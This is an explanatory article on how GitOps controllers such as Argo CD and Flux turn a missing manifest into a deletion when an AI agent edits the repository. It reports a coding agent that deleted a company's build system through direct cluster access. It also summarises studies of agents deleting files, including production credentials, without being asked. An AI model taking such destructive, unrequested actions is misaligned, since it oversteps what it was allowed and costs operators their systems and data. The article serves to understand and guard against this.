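# GitOps auto-sync, pruning and self-healing when an AI agent commits a mistake

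## GitOps, its controllers and AI agents that edit the repository

In GitOps, a team keeps a description of what its computer systems should be running in a Git repository, and software makes the systems match it. Git is the version-control program most programmers use for source code. It records each saved change, called a commit, with its author and date, and lets the team return to any earlier version. OpenGitOps, a standards project whose founding members include Amazon, GitHub and Red Hat, sums up the practice in four principles: the description states the end result rather than the steps to reach it; its storage keeps a complete, unalterable history; software agents fetch it automatically; and those agents continuously compare it with the running system and try to apply it. These software agents are ordinary programs that follow fixed rules, whereas an AI agent is a language model that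 can run commands and edit files.

GitOps is usually used with Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs applications across a group of machines called a cluster. Two programs, Argo CD and Flux, fetch the description and compare it with what is running in the cluster. Because the description is a set of text files, an AI agent can edit it about as easily as a person can, and some teams now let agents do so.

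### Kubernetes objects and manifests

A Kubernetes cluster keeps an object for each thing it should run or provide. The Kubernetes documentation describes an object as a "record of intent". Almost every object has a spec, where the user describes what should exist, and a status, where Kubernetes records what does exist. If the user specifies three copies of a program and one crashes, the status no longer matches the spec, and Kubernetes starts a replacement.

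The copies run in pods. A pod is one container or a few that run together. People seldom create pods directly. Instead, they create a Deployment, which manages a set of pods for a workload that usually "doesn't maintain state", according to Kubernetes' *Deployments*. Any pod in the set can replace any other. A Service gives the set a stable network name and finds its pods by their labels, which are short key-value tags, so pods can be added or removed without changing that name. A Namespace is a compartment of the cluster. Names must be unique within a Namespace but can be reused in another.

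Databases need more than this, because a new pod with an empty disk can't replace the one that failed. A StatefulSet gives each pod a lasting identity and reattaches the same storage when the pod restarts. The pod gets that storage through a PersistentVolumeClaim, a request for a certain amount of disk space, which the cluster binds to a volume.

Deleting a claim is more serious than deleting a Deployment, which can be recreated in full from its manifest. According to Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes*, a volume that the cluster created on demand inherits the reclaim policy of its storage class, which is Delete by default. Under that policy, deleting the claim also deletes the volume and the disk behind it. Kubernetes delays removing a claim that a pod is still using, but only until the pod is gone.

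A manifest is a text file, usually in the YAML format, that declares one or more objects. This one declares a Deployment:

```yaml
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: web
  namespace: shop
spec:
  replicas: 3
  selector:
    matchLabels:
      app: web
  template:
    metadata:
      labels:
        app: web
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: web
        image: example/shop-web:1.4.2
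        ports:
        - containerPort: 80
```

Kubernetes identifies an object by its API group (`apps` in this manifest), type, Namespace and name. It does not use the manifest's file name or directory.

### The shop repository

Suppose a small company sells things online and keeps the manifests for its website in one directory of a Git repository:

```
shop/
  namespace.yaml         Namespace "shop"
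  web-deployment.yaml    Deployment "web", three replicas
  web-service.yaml       Service "web"
  database.yaml          StatefulSet "db" and its Service "db"
  database-claim.yaml    PersistentVolumeClaim "db-data"
```

The Deployment is the one printed above. Customers' requests reach its pods through the Service `web`, which selects every pod with the label `app: web`. Other programs in the cluster can find the Service at `web.shop.svc.cluster.local`. `database.yaml` declares two objects because a StatefulSet needs a Service of its own, which gives the database pod a fixed network name. The orders and customer records are on the volume behind `db-data`.

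The shop repository defines the claim in a separate file, so a commit can remove it like any other object in Git. A team can instead write a claim template inside the StatefulSet. Kubernetes then creates the claim itself and, as Kubernetes' *StatefulSets* explains, keeps it by default when someone deletes the StatefulSet.

### Comparing and acting

Kubernetes works through controllers, programs that run in an endless loop, comparing what exists with what should exist and acting on the difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* gives the analogy of a thermostat, which switches the heating on or off until the room reaches the temperature on the dial. The analogy also illustrates the risk, because a thermostat set to 5 degrees by mistake will reliably let the room go cold.

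Kubernetes' built-in controllers work from the objects in the cluster. They replace a crashed `web` pod because the Deployment `web` still specifies three pods. If somebody deletes the Deployment, they do not recreate its pods, because the specification is gone from the cluster. GitOps adds a higher-level loop that works from the repository. Its desired state is the set of objects that the repository yields at a given commit (Argo CD's term is "target state"), and its live state is the set of objects now in the cluster. In GitOps usage, "the controller" is the program that runs this higher-level loop, Argo CD or Flux.

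When users manage Kubernetes through a directory of declarations, they edit files, and software works out whether to create, change or remove each object. They never write an explicit "delete" command, as they can with kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool. The commit is therefore the same whether a user removes a database claim on purpose or loses its file while tidying up.

### The Argo CD Application and the Flux Kustomization

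Argo CD needs to know which directory belongs to which cluster. An object called an Application holds that information, along with the sync settings. (To sync is to make the live state match the desired state.) For the shop it could read as follows, on the pattern of the sample in AWS's *Argo CD concepts*:

```yaml
apiVersion: argoproj.io/v1alpha1
kind: Application
metadata:
  name: shop
  namespace: argocd
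spec:
  project: default
  source:
    repoURL: <address of the Git repository>
    targetRevision: main
    path: shop
  destination:
    name: in-cluster
    namespace: shop
  syncPolicy:
    automated:
      prune: true
      selfHeal: true
```

The source names a repository, a branch (`main`) and a directory. The destination is the cluster on which Argo CD itself runs. The last four lines hold the three settings on which most of the trouble turns:

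- Automatic sync, or auto-sync, applies a new commit to the cluster without a person starting the operation.
- Pruning deletes live objects that the controller manages and that the desired state no longer contains.
- Self-healing reapplies the desired state when the live state has changed without a new commit.

A change of the last sort, made in the cluster and not in Git, is called drift.

Auto-sync, pruning and self-healing are all optional in Argo CD. Even with auto-sync on, Argo CD doesn't delete an object when its manifest disappears unless the team has enabled pruning. Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* describes this default as a safety mechanism. Self-healing is also off by default. However, the AWS sample turns on all three, and a newcomer might well copy it and lose the protection of the defaults.

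Flux divides the same information between two objects. A GitRepository gives the address and the branch. A Kustomization gives the directory and says what to do with it:

```yaml
apiVersion: kustomize.toolkit.fluxcd.io/v1
kind: Kustomization
metadata:
  name: shop
  namespace: flux-system
spec:
  interval: 10m
  sourceRef:
    kind: GitRepository
    name: infra
  path: ./shop
  prune: true
```

A Kustomization is an object in the cluster and is different from `kustomization.yaml`, a file in the repository that lists the manifests to build. The shop directory has no such file, so Flux generates one from the plain manifests it finds there.

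Flux's Kustomization object has no separate switch for auto-sync. Flux applies new commits automatically and corrects any drift it finds at every interval, until someone sets the `suspend` field. Pruning has no default because Flux's *Kustomization* documentation lists `prune` as a required field, so the author of each Kustomization has to set it to true or false. The example in the documentation sets it to true.

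### Why teams give agents the repository instead of the cluster

HelixML, a company that makes software for running AI agents, described the alternative in *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (June 2026). The author gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, direct access to the company's production cluster through kubectl while his plane waited on the runway. By the time he was back online after takeoff, the agent had deleted Drone, the system that builds and tests the company's code. He spent half the flight rebuilding it and had to ask colleagues to send him the passwords and keys over WhatsApp.

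He argues that the permission was wrong, because the credential that lets an agent resize a volume also lets it delete a Namespace, and because a command run directly against the cluster leaves no commit to revert. The Kubernetes documentation independently supports the second point, listing the lack of change review and of an audit trail among the drawbacks of such commands. The first point is too strong, because Kubernetes can grant the right to modify objects without the right to delete them. A narrower credential was therefore available, although an agent with that credential could still have scaled the build system down to zero.

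HelixML responded by replacing the agent's kubectl access with access to the repository. The agent now receives alerts from the monitoring system, reads the manifests, makes its change on its own branch and opens a pull request, which is a request to merge that branch into `main`. It cannot push to `main` or run commands on the cluster. A person reviews and merges the change, and Flux applies it.

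The first trial began at four in the morning, when an alert fired because Drone's volume was projected to fill within four days. The agent found the setting, checked in the storage system's documentation that the volume could grow while in use, and proposed changing one line to increase the size from 8 to 20 gibibytes. It also warned that the upgrade might not resize the existing claim and included a manual command in the pull request as a fallback. The author merged it. Within minutes the volume went from 91.5% full to 37%, without a restart.

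HelixML sells Helix Org, the agent product in the account, and the post promotes it. The embarrassing half of the story is therefore probably the more trustworthy, but the post omits both the agent's task and the command it ran. The encouraging half is a single successful edit of one line, which shows that the arrangement can work on an easy case but not how the agent or its reviewer would cope with a large reorganisation of the repository.

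This arrangement predates AI agents. *Accelerating Control Systems with GitOps* (Gonzalez and Acosta, 2025) describes how Fermilab, the American particle-physics laboratory, is bringing it to a control system that has run accelerators for over forty years. An engineer there works on a separate branch and opens a pull request. Automated checks analyse the code, build it and run tests, and colleagues review the change. After the merge, Flux updates the cluster to match the repository. HelixML gave its agent the engineer's role, and the post compares the agent to a new hire in the first week.

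### Proposing a change and pushing one

An agent with Git access may be allowed only to propose changes, or it may also be allowed to push to the branch the controller watches, which is `main` in the shop's case. An agent that can only propose changes writes to its own branch, and its edits don't affect the cluster until someone merges them into `main`. If the agent can push to `main`, every push deploys. Argo CD's documentation presents this as a benefit for ordinary build pipelines, which can deploy by committing to Git and need no direct access to Argo CD. The same is true of an agent, so one that can push to `main` can, in practice, change whatever the controller manages. The controller's permissions in the cluster, rather than the agent's, then limit what the agent can change. Those permissions have to be broad enough to create and delete the shop's objects.

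A rule on the Git server has to enforce the difference between agents that can push to `main` and agents that can only open pull requests. If an agent is told to open pull requests but its credential would let it push to `main`, it counts as an agent that can push.

Automatic merging in effect lets an agent push any change that meets the merge rule. HelixML expects to merge pull requests without review if they change only the size of a volume, once the agent has handled some fifty of them correctly. Review can be too slow for these changes, because the disk can fill up while a pull request sits unread for days, and a disk that fills in twenty minutes probably leaves no time for review at all. Where pruning is on, merging a commit that drops a manifest deletes the object, even though the agent, as HelixML points out, "still can't kubectl delete anything". Protection against such deletions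 therefore depends on how strictly the merge rule checks that only the size has changed.

Review makes a wrong change less likely to reach the watched branch, but a tired reviewer can still approve a commit that drops a file. After the merge, the controller treats that commit like any other. Suppose an agent asked to tidy the shop directory removes `database-claim.yaml`, and the commit reaches `main`. The settings in the Application or the Kustomization then affect whether the claim and its data are deleted, how long anyone has to notice, and whether a manual repair to the cluster is still in place a minute later.

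## Mistakes AI agents make when they edit configuration

An agent can lose the shop's database claim by deleting `database-claim.yaml`, moving it out of the `shop` directory, or merging several manifests into one file and leaving the claim out. In a repository with a `kustomization.yaml`, it can also drop the line that lists the file. These commits look different to a reviewer, but the controller builds the same desired state from each of them, without the claim. It is therefore better to sort an agent's mistakes by what the controller finds than by how the agent changed the files.

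### Four kinds of mistake

| What the controller finds | An edit to the shop's configuration that causes it |
|---|---|
| An object is missing | The agent deletes `database-claim.yaml` |
| An object has a new name or path | The agent renames the claim `db-data` to `orders-data`, or moves its file to another directory |
| A field is wrong | The agent sets `replicas: 0` in the Deployment `web` |
| A controller setting has changed | The agent changes `prune: false` to `prune: true` in the Application |

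The size of an edit is a poor guide to the damage it can do. Renaming the PersistentVolumeClaim `db-data` changes one word, but the controller treats the renamed claim as a new object and the old one as removed from Git. Moving the file without changing its contents keeps the object's identity, and the effect depends on whether the new directory belongs to the same Application, another one or none.

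A wrong value in a field leaves every object in place, so turning pruning off gives no protection. Customers may not be able to tell the result from a deleted object. With `replicas: 0`, the Deployment still exists but runs no pods, and a typo in the label that the Service selects leaves the Service with no pods to send requests to. These mistakes are usually easier to repair than the loss of a PersistentVolumeClaim, because the correct value is still in the Git history and no data was lost.

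An agent can change controller settings through Git only if the team keeps its Applications or Kustomizations there too. The manifests in the shop directory may then all be correct even though the rules for applying them have changed. Suppose the team has run for a year with `prune: false`, and the cluster still contains objects whose manifests were removed from Git. If an agent then sets `prune: true`, the next sync can delete all of those objects. Deleting an object that manages others can delete them too, as in the Flux outage of 29 June 2026.

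### Editing a single field

*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) measured wrong fields directly. It gave two language models 83 small changes to make in Kubernetes manifests, such as a new replica count, image version or memory limit. Each prompt named the object, the field and the new value and told the model to change nothing else, so the models had nothing to diagnose. Each model attempted every task with five random seeds, for a total of 415 runs per method and model.

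In one method, the model rewrote the whole file to make the change. Claude Sonnet 5 did this correctly in 405 of 415 runs, or 97.6%. The ten failures occurred on six tasks, all of which the model completed correctly with other seeds, so one correct file on such a task is weak evidence that the next will be correct. On five of the six, the model sometimes dropped the field it was supposed to change. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, was correct in only 2.4% of runs, and its rewrites changed 921 lines on average.

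A discarded early run is more informative about missing objects than the published scores. The main test file is about 9,300 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), but Davineni initially capped the output at 4,000. Sonnet's files stopped partway through, and it scored 2.4%. Davineni treated this as a fault in the test and raised the cap, which was right for a benchmark. But an agent with a similar cap could commit the truncated file. If that file was still valid YAML, every object declared after the cut would be missing from the desired state.

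In another method, the model wrote a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add, with a few neighbouring lines to show where they belong. A strict program rejected nearly all of Sonnet's diffs, mostly because their line numbers were wrong. GNU patch, a standard tool that can tolerate such errors, applied 96.4% of the 415 diffs, including 14.0% of the 415 that it applied incorrectly without an error message.

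This happens because Kubernetes manifests contain repeated lines. A diff that changes `cpu: 100m` to `cpu: 200m` may match several containers equally well. In the shop, the website could get processor time meant for the database, and the controller would apply the change because the manifest would still be valid. A more careful program that located each change by its content and rejected ambiguous matches applied 67.5% of the diffs and misplaced none.

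These percentages may not generalize well. Davineni is a single independent researcher testing his own tool against the alternatives, and about 80 of the 83 tasks edit the same file. The benchmark also leaves out search-and-replace editing, which many coding agents use. Most importantly for pruning, every task changes a single existing value and none involves deleting, moving or renaming anything, so the results don't show how often an agent loses an object.

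In Davineni's own method, ordinary code edits the text instead of the model. The model fills in a short form with the object's type and name, the path to the field, the new value and a reason. The code then finds the object in the repository, uses a YAML parser to locate the exact characters of the old value, and replaces only those. It rejects the request if the object or field is absent, or if several objects match and it can't determine which one is meant. Otherwise it opens a pull request, which it has no code to merge.

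This method scored 100%, but the benchmark supplied the right field and value, and no model took part in the edit. The score shows that the replacement code works, though an agent can still fill in the form wrongly. A separate test of the refusals found that where a manifest reuses a value through a YAML alias (a reference to text elsewhere in the file), the code edited the wrong line instead of refusing.

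For GitOps, the form's main advantage is probably that it limits what an agent can change. It has no entry for deleting a manifest or moving a file. An agent confined to it could still stop the website by setting the replicas to zero, but it could not remove `db-data` from the repository. It also could not do the tidying job that started the trouble in the shop, so a team that wants an agent to reorganise directories has to give it wider access.

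### Deletions that nobody requested

No study found so far reports how often AI agents make unrequested deletions in GitOps repositories. The closest evidence comes from Python code, artificial test directories and pull requests for other infrastructure tools.

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, counted unrequested file deletions directly. They ran three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder) in three open-source agent programs, on tasks in real Python repositories. The rates depended heavily on how the request identified the file:

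| Task | Runs with an unrequested file deletion |
|---|---|
| Delete a file at a given path | 0% |
| Move a function to another file | 0–8% |
| Find and delete the file that doesn't belong in a directory | 10–92% |

The ranges cover the nine combinations of model and agent program. For the last task, the researchers planted a file from an unrelated repository, with broken imports, among the genuine files. GPT-5 had the highest rate, 92%, in the agent program smolagents.

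That figure is probably too harsh. One published prompt for the task tells the agent to delete *all* files that rely on modules it cannot resolve. If the test machine lacked a library that the genuine files needed, an agent could follow the prompt exactly and still delete them. GPT-5 had inspected the files as the benchmark required in 98% of the same runs, so it seems more likely to have misinterpreted an ambiguous request than to have been careless. The shop still has reason to worry, because "remove the manifests we no longer use" is ambiguous in the same way, and the repository alone may not show which programs still need the claim.

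Agents sometimes deleted files when they hadn't been asked to delete anything. In one run that Do and colleagues describe, the agent was asked only to execute a function. It overwrote an existing source file with dummy content to get the function running, then deleted that file while cleaning up. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, written rules about careful behaviour lowered the overall rate of unrequested deletions from 7.0% to 4.5% in one agent program but raised it from 3.3% to 5.0% in another.

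*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers overreach more broadly, including deletions, changes to unrelated settings and reading sensitive files. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to clean up a directory that contains junk, project files and the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the credentials.

Across 500 scenarios, agents overreached in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, to 27.7% in Claude Code with its permission checks off. The permissions around a model may matter more than the choice of model. These rates should not be expected in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only scenarios that separate cautious agents from reckless ones. Also, when a person rechecked 50 runs,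 about a quarter of those flagged turned out to be acceptable.

Stating the permitted scope in the request reduced overreach. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code overreached in 3.9% of runs with such a statement and 15.8% without it. The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. When Qu and colleagues varied the scenarios more widely, the reduction for another model, GLM-4.6, fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

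More recent models look better behaved on average. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) continued real coding sessions with a simulated user and had another model score any overreach from 1 to 10. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged between 1.4 and 1.5, and about seven in ten runs got the lowest possible score. An occasional serious deletion could still occur with a low average, though, and the study did not count deletions separately.

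*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers the largest body of real infrastructure work, with 349,156 pull requests from public GitHub repositories between January 2025 and May 2026. Most were for Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files. In a large subset, language models labelled changes that would or might destroy a resource holding data. The estimated share was 8.5% for people, 4.5% for pull requests under a developer's or bot's account with traces of an agent in the commits, and 1.6% for those openly attributed to an agent.

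The label doesn't show that agents are the safer editors. It doesn't distinguish a deletion that somebody requested from one that nobody wanted, and people may keep the risky jobs for themselves. It is also uncertain, because the validation sample contained only three changes with that label. Two of the study's other findings are more relevant to the shop. About 15% of agents' refactorings, which should leave the running system as it was, carried the same label, though that figure is tentative too. Agents' pull requests were also large. Those under a developer's or bot's account had a median of 302 changed lines, against 71 for people's, and one missing manifest is harder to spot in a larger change.

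### Instruction files that switch pruning on

An agent can turn on pruning by correctly following its instructions. Developers publish guides, often called skills, that an agent reads before it starts a particular kind of work. One guide for Argo CD, yamtam-engine's *argocd-gitops*, ends with a checklist of faults that includes `prune: false`, `selfHeal: false` and storing passwords in Git. It lists `prune: false` because "deleted resources from Git remain in cluster (ghost resources)".

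The complaint is partly fair, because a forgotten Deployment takes up machine capacity and may keep an old, vulnerable program reachable. But the checklist goes against Argo CD's default and has no exception for objects that hold data. An agent following it could mistake a deliberate setting for an error and change it. The guide's sample configuration also turns on pruning and self-healing in a root Application, whose directory contains other Applications.

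cluster-agent-swarm's *gitops*, another guide, supplies a ready-made command that creates an Application with `--auto-prune` and `--self-heal`. It also has a template for an ApplicationSet, an Argo CD object that generates many Applications from one pattern. This one generates an Application for every cluster with the label `environment: production`, with both settings on, and all of them read the same directory. A manifest lost from that directory would be missing from the desired state of every production cluster at once. The guide isn't reckless throughout. It says that every change goes through a pull request, and one of its templates explicitly refuses an empty desired state.

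Both guides are examples from undated copies in online catalogues, and they don't show how many agents work from instructions like these. There is some evidence that agents follow such files, however. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on ordinary application code in projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, rewrote working code to match the outdated instructions in 20 of 80 runs. Claude Code never did. When writing new code, both usually followed the file over the existing code. After the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, 91.4% of the agents' choices matched the existing code.

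A team could likewise write in its instructions for the agent that `prune: false` is deliberate. It should also check any routine Git commands in those instructions. The cluster-agent-swarm guide tells the agent to run `git add -A` before the end of every session, which stages every change in the working directory, including deletions. If a clean-up script removed `database-claim.yaml` an hour earlier, the next commit will include the deletion even though the agent never decided to delete the claim.

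## How automatic sync and pruning turn a missing file into a deletion

Suppose the agent's next commit deletes `web-deployment.yaml`, the file that declares the shop's website, and leaves the other four files unchanged. The shop's Application has auto-sync and pruning on, so the website goes down between a few seconds and a few minutes after the commit reaches `main`.

### From the push to the deletion

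The push itself changes nothing in the cluster. The controller first has to detect that `main` points to a new commit. It can check the Git server at intervals (polling), or the server can send it a message whenever someone pushes (a webhook).

The controller then fetches the commit and renders it, turning the files into a final list of objects. The shop's files are plain manifests, so the list contains only what they declare. The commit reduces the list from six objects to five. The original six were the Namespace `shop`, the Deployment `web`, the StatefulSet `db`, the Services `web` and `db`, and the claim `db-data`.

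Next, the controller compares this list with the live state. Five objects match. The Deployment `web` is still running and the controller's records show it as managed, but it is missing from the new list, so Argo CD marks the Application as OutOfSync. According to Argo CD's documentation, auto-sync runs only on OutOfSync Applications. Flux has no equivalent step and applies the manifests whenever the commit changes.

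During the sync, the controller applies the five remaining manifests, which changes nothing because they already match the cluster. It also sends Kubernetes a request to delete the Deployment, and Kubernetes then removes its three pods. The Service `web` keeps its name and address but has no pods to send requests to, so customers get an error.

Both controllers report the deletion as a success. The live state matches Git again, so Argo CD shows the Application as Synced, and Flux marks the Kustomization as ready with the reason `ReconciliationSucceeded`. A team that only gets alerts about failed syncs won't be notified of the deletion.

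Flux users can improve on this by adding the Deployment `web` to the Kustomization's `healthChecks` list. The Kustomization should then fail its health check once the Deployment is gone, which draws attention to the deletion but doesn't prevent it. Setting `wait: true` makes Flux check every object it has applied, but according to Flux's documentation it also makes Flux ignore the `healthChecks` list, so the check for the missing Deployment no longer runs.

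### How long the mistake stays harmless

With polling, the delay depends mostly on when the commit lands between two polls. Older Argo CD documentation gives a fixed default interval of 180 seconds, while the newest gives 120 seconds plus a random delay (jitter) of up to 60 seconds. The scaling guide published with version 3.2.1 still gives three minutes, though it also mentions the jitter setting. The longest wait is three minutes in all of them.

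These are defaults, and a team can change the interval through `timeout.reconciliation` in the ConfigMap `argocd-cm`, which holds Argo CD's general settings. According to Argo CD's upgrade notes for version 2.1, that setting replaced the command-line flag `--app-resync`, so an old installation may still set its interval with that flag.

Flux checks for new commits at the interval set on the GitRepository, and handles a change as soon as it finds one. The example in Flux's documentation sets this interval to five minutes, so with that value the Deployment would last at most about five minutes. The `interval: 10m` on the shop's Kustomization doesn't add to that delay, because it sets how often Flux checks for drift when nothing has changed in Git.

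The delay matters because someone might revert the commit in time. A polling controller renders the newest commit on the branch, so it never acts on a deletion that is reverted before the next poll. If somebody pushes the revert one minute after the bad commit, the chance that it arrives before the next poll is about 67% with a fixed three-minute interval, 80% with a five-minute Flux interval, and 60% with the newer Argo CD default, assuming the jitter is evenly distributed. With a working webhook, the chance is close to zero.

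Recovery goes through the same steps as the deletion. Argo CD's rollback function doesn't work on an Application with auto-sync enabled, so the usual way to recover is to revert the commit, wait for the controller to detect the revert, and then wait for the new pods to start.

Another error can delay the deletion indefinitely, because auto-sync doesn't start on an Application in an error state, and Flux deletes nothing if it can't build the manifests. Suppose the agent's commit also contains a typo that makes `database.yaml` invalid. The deletion is then delayed, perhaps for hours, until a colleague fixes the typo without noticing the missing file. That fix triggers the deletion and takes down the website, although the mistake was in the agent's commit.

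### Measured times

We found no published measurement of pruning itself, but *Performance Evaluation of Intent-Based Networking Scenarios* (Ghosh, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) measured the steps before it. The study, from the British technology organisation Digital Catapult, compared Argo CD, Flux and Google's similar controller, Config Sync. All three ran on a small cluster hosted on one eight-core machine with 16 GB of memory. A script pushed manifests for Nginx, a lightweight web server, to a GitLab repository, and webhooks notified the controllers.

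One experiment deployed a single application with 1 to 100 replicas, and another deployed up to 90 applications at once. The researchers repeated each configuration 20 times. They measured synchronisation time from the end of the push until the controller reported the new commit. They also give a reconciliation time for acting on the difference, but their published procedure doesn't show when that measurement starts or stops.

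| Single application | Mean synchronisation time | Synchronisation time, range in the text | Reconciliation time, range in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argo CD | 2.83 s | 1–10 s | 0.5–0.8 s |
| Flux | 2.58 s | 1–10 s | 0.5–5 s |
| Config Sync | 217.53 s | 50–100 s | 0.8–8 s |

The Config Sync figures can't all be right, because the mean lies far outside the range. Ghosh and colleagues trace the slowness to a polling setting that the open-source version doesn't retain outside Google Cloud, so the result reflects that setting more than how fast Config Sync can be. The paper is careless elsewhere too, calling Flux the least resource-intensive of the three tools and, a page later, more compute-intensive than Argo CD.

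The paper's mean reconciliation times are far lower than these ranges, only 0.01 seconds for Argo CD, but they appear to be times per replica. In the experiment with many applications, Argo CD's mean was 0.14 seconds. For 50 applications, that comes to 7 seconds, close to the 7.5 seconds reported in the text. A large commit therefore takes only seconds longer to process.

The figures for Argo CD and Flux are consistent enough for a rough estimate. The experiments only created objects, and the researchers cleaned up between runs with kubectl instead of removing files from Git. However, a commit that deletes a file goes through the same detection and comparison, and a request to delete one Deployment is quick. Combining the benchmark with the documented intervals gives these times from the push to the deletion request:

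| How the controller detects the commit | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Webhook, Argo CD or Flux | about 2 seconds | about 15 seconds |
| Polling, Argo CD defaults | a few seconds | about 3 minutes |
| Polling, Flux with a five-minute GitRepository interval | a few seconds | about 5 minutes |

A big repository with many templates may take longer to render than an Nginx manifest, so a large company may not match the fastest times. Still, the choice between Argo CD and Flux makes little difference to the shop. Turning on webhooks, which teams do to deploy sooner, makes far more difference because it removes nearly all the time in which somebody could revert a mistake.

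### The pruning rule

Pruning comes down to subtracting sets:

```
deleted = managed − rendered − protected
```

The managed set contains the objects the controller has recorded as belonging to this Application or Kustomization. The rendered set contains the objects it rendered from the new commit. The protected set contains the objects someone has exempted from pruning, for instance with an annotation. In the shop, all six objects are managed and none is protected, but the controller renders only five from the new commit. The Deployment `web` is missing from the rendered set, so the controller deletes it.

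Only the managed set is a record of the past. A seventh object created by hand in the Namespace would also be missing from Git, but the controller would have no record of managing it and would leave it alone. Argo CD and Flux keep this record in different places, which sometimes changes what gets deleted.

Argo CD marks each object with the Application's name, in a label or an annotation, and later searches the cluster for objects with that mark. Argo CD Operator, which installs and configures Argo CD, has a setting to change the label's key, which helps if another tool already writes to the same label. Labels can be unreliable because people and programs copy them. Suppose an engineer exports the live Deployment `web`, renames it `web-test` and applies it by hand. The copy keeps the label, so Argo CD can treat `web-test` as part of the shop's Application and prune it because no manifest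 declares it.

Flux keeps a list, the inventory, in the status of the Kustomization object. Each entry records the Namespace, name, API group, type and version of an object that Flux has successfully applied. For the shop, the list would include these two:

```
shop_web_apps_Deployment                 v1
shop_db-data__PersistentVolumeClaim      v1
```

The second line has a double underscore because claims belong to Kubernetes' core group, which has an empty name. Neither entry contains a file name, so renaming `web-deployment.yaml` to `website.yaml` has no effect.

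The two methods probably differ most when a team turns pruning on late. Argo CD's marks stay on objects whose manifests disappeared while pruning was off, so it can still find and delete them a year later. Flux's inventory covers what it has applied from the current commit, so such objects should drop off the list. Flux should then leave them alone once pruning is on, and the team has to find and remove them by hand.

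### The same commit with other settings

If pruning is off, auto-sync still applies the agent's commit, but the Deployment keeps running. In Argo CD, the Application remains OutOfSync, which helps people notice that a resource in the cluster has no manifest. A person can then restore the file or run a manual sync with the prune option ticked.

| Settings | What happens to the Deployment `web` |
|---|---|
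| Argo CD without auto-sync | Keeps running until a person syncs with pruning |
| Argo CD with `automated: {}` | Keeps running, because pruning is off by default |
| Argo CD with `automated` and `prune: true` | Argo CD deletes it |
| Argo CD with `prune: true` and `enabled: false` | Keeps running, because auto-sync is off |
| Flux with `prune: false` | Keeps running |
| Flux with `prune: true` | Flux deletes it |

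The `enabled` field is a recent addition to Argo CD. With `enabled: false`, a team can switch off auto-sync and keep the pruning and self-healing settings in the file for later. According to the documentation, Argo CD treats an empty value as true, so an agent that removes the line while tidying the Application could turn on both auto-sync and pruning.

In Flux, leaving out a line can't turn pruning on, because `prune` is a required field.

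With either controller, a Deployment that survives because pruning is off no longer receives updates, including security fixes. Self-healing also won't restore it if someone deletes it by hand, because its manifest is no longer in Git. These are drawbacks of leaving pruning off indefinitely. After a mistaken deletion, though, keeping the Deployment running is usually better, since restoring the file puts it back under management with no downtime.

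### Four reasons why a manifest can be missing

An object can be missing from the rendered list because nobody wants it any more, which is the case pruning exists for. It can also be missing because its file has moved to a directory that another Application reads, because its name was changed by mistake, or because the rendering step no longer includes its file, even though the file is still there and correct. The controller treats all four cases the same way because it has no input that distinguishes them. Git stores a commit message explaining the change, but neither controller uses it to decide what to prune.

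Rendering failures are the hardest to spot in review because the manifest itself hasn't changed. Flux can fill in variables after it builds the manifests. Suppose the Deployment's name in the file is `${prefix}web` and a ConfigMap sets `prefix` to `eu-`, so the live object is `eu-web`. The team has marked the ConfigMap as optional and defines some other variables elsewhere. If an agent deletes the ConfigMap, the reviewer sees only the removal of a small settings file. Flux then replaces the undefined variable with an empty string, as its documentation specifies. The name becomes `web`, so Flux creates a new Deployment with that name and prunes `eu-web`.

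If the ConfigMap were not optional, the same mistake would do no damage, because Flux would report a failed reconciliation and delete nothing. The controllers stop only when they can't produce the list of objects, and they continue if the list is produced with an object missing. A truncated manifest therefore stops them only if the cut leaves invalid YAML.

If an agent deletes one file from the shop's directory, Flux prunes one object, but if it deletes or renames the whole directory, Flux reports that the path doesn't exist and prunes nothing. Flux also fails by default when a configuration refers to a component (a reusable piece kept in another directory) and that directory is gone. A team that sets `ignoreMissingComponents: true` to silence the error also removes the failure that stopped the deletion.

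Before turning on an option, a team would therefore do well to check whether it leaves out a resource instead of raising an error. Optional references and ignored paths normally help a pipeline run more smoothly, but with pruning on, they also make a mistake more likely to be treated as an intentional removal.

### Deleting a Namespace or a type

The damage is far greater if the agent deletes `namespace.yaml` instead of the Deployment's file. The pruning rule again selects a single object, the Namespace `shop`, but when Kubernetes deletes a Namespace, it also deletes everything inside it.

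That includes the website, the database and the claim `db-data`, even though their manifests are still in Git. It also includes objects the controller never managed, such as a password somebody stored there by hand or another team's program. If the storage class uses the default reclaim policy, the volume with the orders and customer records is deleted too. Prune protection on the claim doesn't help, because it only stops the controller from deleting the claim, and here Kubernetes itself deletes it.

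The controller can't repair the damage on its next pass, because its five remaining manifests are for objects that belong in the `shop` Namespace, and Flux doesn't create a missing Namespace by itself. Once somebody restores `namespace.yaml`, the controller recreates all six objects within minutes. The dashboard may then look normal, even though the running website is connected to an empty database.

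A custom resource definition, or CRD, adds a new type of object to Kubernetes, such as Application or Kustomization. Deleting a CRD can spread the damage across the whole cluster, because Kubernetes also deletes every object of that type in every Namespace.

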